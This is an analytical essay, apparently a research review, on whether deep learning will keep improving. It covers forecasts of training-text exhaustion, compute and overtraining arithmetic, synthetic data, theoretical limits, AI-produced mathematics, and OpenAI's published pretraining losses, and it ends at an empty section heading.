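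Nearly all of the increase came from the researchers learning that more of the existing text was usable. New writing added little, since they estimated that the total amount of text grows by about 7% a year. Demand grew much as they had expected. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 central estimate for the entire stock of high-quality text.

### When demand would reach the stock

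The simpler of Epoch AI's two projections extends the past growth of datasets. In the 2022 paper, the largest language datasets were doubling every 15.8 months. Stanford's 2025 AI Index puts the doubling time at eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The table starts with Llama 3 in April 2024 and shows when a dataset growing at each rate would match a fixed stock of text.

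| Effective stock (tokens) | Doubling every 15.8 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | late 2027 | early 2026 |
| 300 trillion | end of 2029 | early 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | spring 2032 | spring 2028 |

The dates cover the same years as Epoch AI's 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, although they come from different inputs. At the faster rate, a stock ten times as large delays exhaustion by only a little over two years.

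The other projection starts from computation. A standard approximation for training a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (mostly the network's weights) and D the number of tokens. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

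With a fixed budget of operations, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best balance in 2022, and found that it was about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this compute-optimal training. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 0.3 × D², or D = √(C / 0.3)

A run of 10²⁷ operations therefore needs about 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. Using all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations and 15 trillion parameters. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the computation, a hundred times the computation needs only ten times the text. Epoch AI estimated that using the stock would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a scale it expected developers to reach in 2028. With 300 trillion tokens, that corresponds to about 11 tokens per parameter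 instead of 20.

The largest runs are still well short of either figure. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the largest that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that The New York Times, using Epoch AI's estimates, put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷. The compute-optimal dataset for GPT-6 Astra would be at most about a fifth of the stock. The estimate probably includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone would need even less human text.

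Epoch AI finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from 10²⁷ operations in the autumn of 2026, runs growing at that rate would reach 2.7 × 10²⁸ in about two years and 5 × 10²⁸ in about two and a half. The central estimate of when compute-optimal training would run out of text is therefore late 2028 or early 2029, barely changed since 2024.

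Growth has not been steady, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of one flagship model than for that of its predecessor. One reason was market pressure, since a larger run would have taken longer, and another was a shortage of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You said that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of the chips then in use. OpenAI had about 500,000, and he thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to use around half of them for three months when the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

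Newer chips eased that constraint. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be possible by 2030, and expects electricity to become the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate of the stock but below the top of the interval.

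### Small models, large models and sparse models

Few developers aim for the compute-optimal balance, because it minimises loss for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining, produces a slightly worse model for the same training budget, but one that is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

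If a developer overtrains a model by a factor of k, using 20 × k tokens per parameter, the text needed for a given amount of computation grows with the square root of k. The amount of computation at which the stock of text runs out is inversely proportional to k.

| Overtraining factor | Tokens for a run of 10²⁷ operations | Parameters | Operations that would use 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
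| 1 | 58 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 129 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 183 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 577 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI built a simple model of developers' revenues and costs and found that overtraining by as much as 100 times could maximise profit, depending on how demand responds to better AI models. It projected that the stock of text would be fully used by 2027 with overtraining of 5 times, and by 2025 with 100 times. The degree of overtraining, which is a business decision, affects the projected date more than any plausible error in counting web pages.

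Some companies may also have made that decision already. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) overtrained 100 times with 10²⁷ operations would need nearly twice as much text as the central estimate of the stock. Either developers don't overtrain their largest models that much, or they have found text that Epoch AI did not count.

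The opposite approach, undertraining, stretches a fixed dataset by making the model larger, with diminishing returns. In the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, loss is the sum of a constant, a part that shrinks as the model grows, and a part that shrinks as the dataset grows. A larger model can't reduce the last part. Suppose the two shrinking parts are equal and each falls as the 0.35th power of its input. Even an infinitely large model would then remove only half of the reducible loss. Compute-optimal training could achieve the same by increasing both model and dataset about sevenfold, which takes roughly 50 times the computation. Epoch AI estimates that undertraining can deliver at most the equivalent of about 100 times the computation. That would match several years of growth at recent rates, but the resulting models would be very expensive to run.

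Sparse models, often called mixtures of experts, complicate the calculation further because they send each token through only some of their parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, so it's unclear whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. Suppose a tenth are active at a time. If the rule applies to the active ones, a run of 10²⁷ operations still needs 58 trillion tokens, and the full model has 29 trillion parameters. If it applies to all of them, the same run needs 183 trillion tokens, as with tenfold overtraining.

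The two counts differ widely for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter in total and 480 per active parameter. Training sparse models this way takes more text per unit of computation than Epoch AI assumed in its main projection.

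### Repeating and filtering text

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of repetition:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of times the model goes through them again after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the distinct text, almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. With 75 trillion distinct tokens, four passes would be equivalent to about 280 trillion.

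More repetition could therefore help, but Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the first few passes, which help most. More recent evidence also casts some doubt on repeating text many more times. In a 2026 study cited by Patel and Han, dozens of passes through a small, carefully chosen dataset gave worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality.

Their own experiment concerns filtering. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset from the same year. They then trained models with many combinations of recipe and dataset. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss is not directly comparable between models trained on different datasets.

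At 10¹⁹ operations, models needed 12.0 times less computation to reach a given score with the newer data, and 3.7 times less with the newer recipes. That is a gain of about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

A compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, from 2019, had about 9 billion, enough for such a run without repeating any text. The gain from data therefore probably came mainly from better text rather than more of it. Under the compute-optimal rule, reaching the same score with a twelfth of the computation also takes about 3.5 times less text. So although better filtering leaves less text to train on, it can also reduce the amount needed.

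It is doubtful that this carries over to the largest models. GPT-6 Astra used about a hundred million times as much computation as the largest models in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare, while a very large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if much of it is poor. They also think the main value of newer model designs was to make very large runs possible at all, which a small-scale test can't measure. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered a great deal to past progress, but much weaker evidence about how much filtering is left to do. They do mention one reason for optimism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which is that AI systems could try out datasets on small models themselves.

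### Text written by models

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data, written by models, could make the stock of training data "virtually infinite", but they were unsure how useful it would be or what it would cost. The quantity is no longer in doubt. Parekh reports that Google's products now process about 3,200 trillion tokens a month, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text, though much of that is users' input. The cost isn't prohibitive either. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so a model could write a dataset for a successor of the same size with about a third of the compute needed to train the successor on it.

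The harder question is whether a model can learn anything from text that a similar model wrote. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on the output of an earlier version, then trained another on the output of that one, and so on. Each generation was worse than the one before, an effect they called model collapse.

Rare features of the text disappear first. Suppose an expression occurs in one text in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained only on that sample is unlikely to produce it. Later models trained on that model's output can't recover what is missing. Common expressions make up a growing share of the text, so it becomes less varied with each generation.

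Collapse is mainly a danger when model-written text replaces human text, and developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result for a simple regression model. If each generation's data replaces the last, error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new data is added to the old, successive generations add error in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

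Avoiding collapse does not necessarily improve a model. In 2024 Epoch AI thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers. Checking adds information that the model's guesses lacked, so keeping only the correct attempts gives a dataset better than the model's average output.

Rewriting human text is another use. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text. Training on the original text ten times gave about 24% accuracy on short factual questions. Training ten times on one rewritten version gave 27%, and training once on each of ten different rewritten versions gave 29%. Rewriting added no new knowledge, because the facts all came from people, but it made repetition more useful.

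Patel and Han say the leading companies obviously use a lot of synthetic data, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and call its value a crucial question. New web pages are also a less reliable source of human text than they used to be. Parekh cites a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English-language web articles rose above half by late 2024 and then levelled off.

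### Private text, images and video

Public text is only part of what people write. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points out that developers built almost all recent models on data from the public web. OpenMined makes tools for learning from private data, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is fair. Companies hold enormous amounts of email, records and messages. Epoch AI nevertheless expected little large-scale use of private messages, because of legal problems and because the messages are split among rival companies.

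There is far more video than text in bytes, but the number of training tokens it adds depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI treats a second of video as equivalent to about 30 text tokens. YouTube users were uploading about 500 hours of video a minute, according to the 2022 paper, or roughly 28 trillion tokens a year at that rate. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which predict how physical scenes develop, on 20 million hours of video. That is about 2 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's conversion, while Parekh gives Nvidia's count as 9,000 trillion. The two counts differ by a factor of about 4,000 for the same footage, so a combined total of text and video tokens is a poor measure of whether the shortage is over. Video would ease the shortage only if training on it made models better at the things people want from text, and in 2024 Epoch AI counted learning from other kinds of data among the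 innovations still to come.

### What the forecast predicts, and whether it has come true

Villalobos and colleagues predicted a limit on the supply of text for pretraining if datasets kept growing as they had. They did not predict that language models would stop improving. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that progress beyond 2030 would require innovations such as synthetic data or more efficient learning, and that it expected them to succeed because a shortage would attract money to them. A commenter on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described an even milder "soft consensus" within Epoch that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than computation, but added that this was more intuition than rigorous research.

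Public discussion was less careful. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press report, described text running out around the turn of the decade, but its headline ended with "as early as 2026", the first year of the interval. By early 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had spoken of "peak data", and Elon Musk had claimed that developers had used up all human data for AI training.

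By December 2026 the 2022 forecast had failed in the sense that matters to developers. Datasets outgrew the estimated stock of high-quality text roughly when predicted, but developers carried on with text that the researchers had not counted. The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because the leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether any training run has used the whole effective stock. A dense model of GPT-6 Astra's size would have needed about 27-fold overtraining to use it all. That much overtraining is possible if Patel and Han's account of the industry is right, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

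There is also no sign that a shortage of text has held back the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen faster since early 2026, which is also evidence against a shortage. Patel and Han think pretraining would stall if synthetic data turned out to be of little use, but they say they have no active reason to believe this will happen.

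## Theoretical arguments that deep learning will stop improving

Deep learning could stop improving even if developers never ran short of training text. Researchers have argued that extra computation brings ever smaller gains, that small mistakes add up over a long answer, that some problems take more steps in sequence than a network can perform, and that a model that learns from human writing can't form concepts humans don't already have.

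### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws often take the form

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of training computation and a and α are numbers that researchers fit to data. L₀ is the part of the loss that no training can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Training can reduce only the other part, and halving it takes

2^(1/α)

times the computation. If α is 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million. Ten times the computation would remove only 11% of the reducible loss.

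The general shape of the curve is well supported. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such curves in 2020. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, says that scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models remarkably well, though some simple ones have broken down.

The value of α is much less certain. A curve fitted to the whole loss has a smaller exponent than one fitted to the reducible part, because L₀ doesn't shrink. If L₀ makes up 60% of the loss and the reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.175, the whole loss falls with an exponent of only 0.07. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an α of roughly 0.175, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation rather than a million times.

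Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these rates multiply "effective" computation by about 11 each year. The table shows how long it would take to halve the reducible loss if these rates held.

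| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years if α = 0.175 | Years if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.5 times | 10 | 34 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 2.6 | 9 |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 11 times | 1.6 | 6 |

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, since in six years it would rise more than 200-fold. Algorithms may also become harder to improve. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip industry needs 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain the same rate of progress. They think AI systems that do research could more than make up for this, but nobody yet knows by how much.

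Even a reliable forecast of a model's loss would not predict its abilities. Suppose a model must get 50 tokens in a row right to complete a task, and its average loss on those tokens is L. Its chance of success is e^(−50L), so each halving of the loss replaces that chance with its square root. Starting from 0.5%, three halvings raise it to 7%, then 27%, then 52%. A slow decline in loss can therefore produce rapid progress on a task, at least until the success rate gets close to 100%. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if effective computation keeps growing exponentially, abilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between.

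A power law has no point at which improvement stops, but it supports a prediction that progress will become more expensive. Developers will stop paying for it when the next gain is worth less than it costs. That point depends on what people will pay for better AI, which can't be calculated from the formula.

### Compounding error

If a 50-token answer can fail at any token, a much longer one seems hopeless. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning to argue that language models were doomed. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes to LeCun and others the view that such models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". A model writes one token at a time and bases each on the tokens before it, including any mistakes. If each token is wrong with probability e, then a run of n tokens is entirely right with probability

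(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the model gets all 100 tokens right 37% of the time. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000. The formula also applies to better models, so halving the error rate only doubles the length they can manage with a given chance of success.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong token ruins the answer for good. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the formula gives an upper limit on success, because one error makes the next more likely. But if e is the average error rate, this has the opposite effect, because clustered errors leave more runs with none. For example, if a 1% error rate comes from occasional bursts of 100 bad tokens, about 90% of 1,000-token runs contain no mistake. If e is instead the error rate after a correct start, what happens after the first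 mistake doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run.

Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the many that are easy to predict from grammar and context. In the studies it collects, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The paper suggests that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text and may level off. It calls this argument "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates on key and other tokens in the same test.

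A model's ability to correct its errors probably matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of LeCun's argument, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. A model can undo errors by rereading its work or by running a program to test it. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − r). The table compares the assumptions, with an error rate of 1% on every token that matters.

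| Assumption | Success over 1,000 tokens | Success over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token matters and errors are permanent | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 9% of tokens matter | 40% | 0.01% |
| 90 tokens matter, however long the text | 40% | 40% |
| Every token matters, but the model repairs 99% of errors | 90% | 37% |

In three of the four rows, success still falls exponentially with length. LeCun was right that any fixed rate of unrepaired errors will ruin a long enough text. His argument fails as a forecast because it doesn't establish what length is too long, and because developers can lower the error rate.

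Mistakes that stay in the text may also mislead a model that could otherwise recover. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a formula in which the failure rate grows by a constant factor at each step. A rate that starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% a step reaches about 0.7% after 200 steps. The formula is a rough illustration, not fitted to data, and it assumes that an error's influence never fades.

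Long projects are a good practical test. As an example of what AI can now do, Genewein and colleagues cite its moving Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, that is 5 million tokens. To have an even chance of writing them all correctly, a model would have to average less than one mistake per seven million tokens. The AI far more likely made many mistakes and used compilers and tests to help find and fix them.

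### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Checking work takes extra reasoning, which also helps with a limit set by the network's structure. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A model with 100 layers performs the same number of steps in sequence for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. Adding chips lets it do more work in parallel at each step, but doesn't give it more steps.

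*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and the prediction of physical systems. The paper illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people hardly help, even if the total work is the same.

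Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this precise. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of logic gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Earlier researchers had proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in this class in a single pass. The larger class TC also lets the depth grow, but only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC.

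Their simplest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The obvious way to find a cell in row 1,000 is to work through the rows in order. A general method for finding such cells quickly in parallel would give a similar shortcut for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most theorists believe no such universal shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it.

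If they are right, no network of fixed depth and practical width can solve every case of an inherently serial problem in one pass. A wider network could make up for the missing depth, but it would have to be exponentially large. Liu and colleagues also prove a new result about diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise over many steps. Even with unlimited steps, these models remain in TC⁰ if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰ and well trained, and the output has a fixed size.

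These results concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues point out that most cases that come up in practice might have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

The theorem also covers only a fixed number of passes. When a model reasons step by step, it adds each token it writes to its input and runs again. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs about a million steps in sequence, and it can write more for a harder problem. Liu and colleagues say that a transformer used this way can solve inherently serial problems. They also cite 2025 experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

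OpenAI had introduced models that reason at length in 2024, before the hypothesis appeared, so developers already had a way around this limit. But long chains of reasoning take time. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a billion tokens would take almost four months, and using more chips would not shorten that if every step depended on the last. A longer chain also gives the model more chances to make mistakes, so it helps only if the model can correct enough of them.

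### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible limit on the ideas models can produce, however long they reason. Models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They might combine these concepts with superhuman speed and memory but be unable to form new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, proposed this "abstraction barrier" based on the philosophical claim that computation can't discover basic new concepts without an agent whose experience connects symbols to the physical world.

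The report illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as they use today, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. According to the report, this model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. This is probably true, but no person of that time could have done it either. Humans needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements, including those of Mercury's orbit. A fair comparison would let the model make observations and build on its own results for as long.

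Physical science needs experiments, which can't go faster than the chemical reactions or living things they study. This would slow down any researcher, human or artificial. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is a better test of whether models can form new concepts.

AI systems solved many long-open mathematical problems in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a model might find through a wide search, without any new idea.

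The best-known paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that controls how regularly prime numbers occur. According to the hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in even a narrow strip of constant width. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that a person who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

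These results refute a simple version of the abstraction barrier, in which models that learn from human work can't go beyond what humans have already established. They are weaker evidence on whether models can invent new concepts, because many of the proofs clearly build on human ideas. Leech and colleagues write that the 7/8 paper contains a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his in the "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Alpöge has called an early part of the Riemann proof a "descendant" of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

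Another paper in the release offers better evidence of independent thinking. It settles whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians answered this question for whole numbers in 1970 but could not extend the answer to fractions, because they had no suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition. Dropping an approach that had failed for decades is hard to describe as merely repeating what people have written, though it is not the same as inventing a concept.

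Mathematicians may need years to decide how new the ideas are. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in the 372 solutions, but people have yet to understand most of them. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. Even if they are right, a lack of human understanding is not evidence that the proofs lack new concepts, because a new concept would probably be hard to recognise at first.

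The barrier is also hard to test because those who argue for it have not agreed on what counts as a new concept. Newton's calculus drew on earlier methods for finding tangents and areas, so a determined sceptic could call it recombination too. A more useful test would be whether mathematicians adopt definitions that AI systems introduce and use them to solve other problems.

### From theorem to conjecture

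The serial limit argument is the strongest, since it follows from a theorem and an assumption that most complexity theorists accept. The argument from diminishing returns comes next. It rests on a regularity that researchers have observed many times, but they have not settled its exponent or reliably linked it to ability. The algebra of the compounding error argument is correct, but its premises are false for a system that checks its work. This argument is still stronger than the one for an abstraction barrier, because researchers can measure how often models make and repair mistakes, while the barrier is a conjecture about something nobody has defined clearly.

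The arguments rank differently by the threat they pose to future progress. Step-by-step reasoning already gets around the serial limit by taking more time, much as thin blades and slower rotation got around the well-documented losses at propeller tips. The argument from diminishing returns is less exact, and is more like the one about piston engines, whose weight kept rising. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can offset the rising cost of improving deep learning, but only while engineers keep finding improvements.

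## What happened to pretraining between 2022 and 2026

By the end of 2024, several well-informed people thought that the gains from pretraining were running out. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued in December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that computing power would keep growing but the supply of data would not, because there is only one internet. He called this "peak data" and concluded that pretraining in its existing form would end. He expected progress to continue through other means, such as AI agents, synthetic data and models that use more computation on each answer.

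According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told journalists that their next models were falling short of expectations. All three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to later stages of training and to methods that use several steps for each answer. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, observed that for a year the leading developers had released surprisingly strong smaller models but no dramatically better bigger ones. For example, Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 but never released the larger Claude 3.5 Opus it had announced.

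The claim that pretraining was ending could mean either that extra pretraining had stopped working or that it was no longer worth the money. In the first case, loss would level off even when a developer used far more computation. In the second, loss would keep falling with more computation, but companies would stop paying for it. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the companies published their models' scores on tests of ability but not their pretraining losses.

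### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its models' losses on 22 November 2026 because Pachocki wanted developers to use them to agree on common safety limits. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Because the code is private, copies are unlikely to have entered the training data from the web.

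OpenAI had used a test of this kind before. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, fitted a scaling law to these models' losses on internal code, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after GPT-4's training began. The prediction was very accurate, so by 2023 OpenAI had good evidence that more computation would lower this kind of loss by a predictable amount.

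The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then changed little until late 2025, when it fell below 0.8. The table converts these losses into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, and into the storage an ideal compression program would need.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | 1.43 |
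| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.76 (about the level of the latest models) | 47% | 1.10 |

A rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a passage of 50 tokens, the better model gives the exact text about 1,800 times the probability that the weaker model does.

In their analysis for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The slower rate averages two quite different periods. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the break in February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for all of that fall. The 2026 pace is therefore a sharp change from the previous three years, but much less of a change from the period when OpenAI was moving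 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with a curve for its own models, and that curve also falls over time. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A decline at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's decline is a quirk of one test, but it doesn't by itself confirm the sudden change of pace.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

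The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. The test consists of code, and developers have emphasized code more in training recent models. A model trained on more code would do better on the test even if it were no better at predicting anything else.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov took 19 open weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all dating from after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and the choice of collection made little difference to his results. However, OpenAI might have increased its share of code more abruptly than the developers in Ivanov's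 sample did. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over even 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of only 0.02. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true error is larger, but every model was tested on the same text, which makes comparisons between them more reliable.

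How OpenAI cuts text into tokens could matter more. The company switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96. The models could therefore have improved during part of the flat stretch. To explain the fall in 2026, OpenAI would have had to switch to a vocabulary that used about 20% more tokens for the same code, which it had little reason to do because the models would be slower and more expensive to run.

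The fall is probably real, but the exact ratio of seven between the two rates is less reliable. It comes from at most 13 points, and the slower rate is so small that a modest correction would change the ratio a lot.

### Why loss stayed flat for so long

Mowshowitz read the figures as showing that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's pretraining, although nearly three years separate the two models. OpenAI did not scale up the base models of its main products very much in those years, and a scaling law predicts lower loss only if the developer uses more computation or uses it better. The small improvement therefore does not by itself contradict the scaling laws, although it looks like the plateau people were describing in late 2024.

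*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and then quietly retired the model. GPT-4.5 was the best available test of whether pretraining had stopped working, and it showed that pretraining still worked. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's and similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. But it was very expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and stopped offering it to them within five months.

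Better training methods should have lowered loss somewhat even without more computation, but OpenAI seems to have used much of that improvement to cut costs instead. GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, but at launch it cost developers $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's price. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but a fall that large suggests that OpenAI could match GPT-4 with a much cheaper model, which is progress that a chart of loss by release date doesn't show.

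The employees who spoke to journalists in 2024 were probably right that larger models were disappointing as products, but some people wrongly inferred that larger models had stopped learning more from pretraining.

### How reasoning models kept improving

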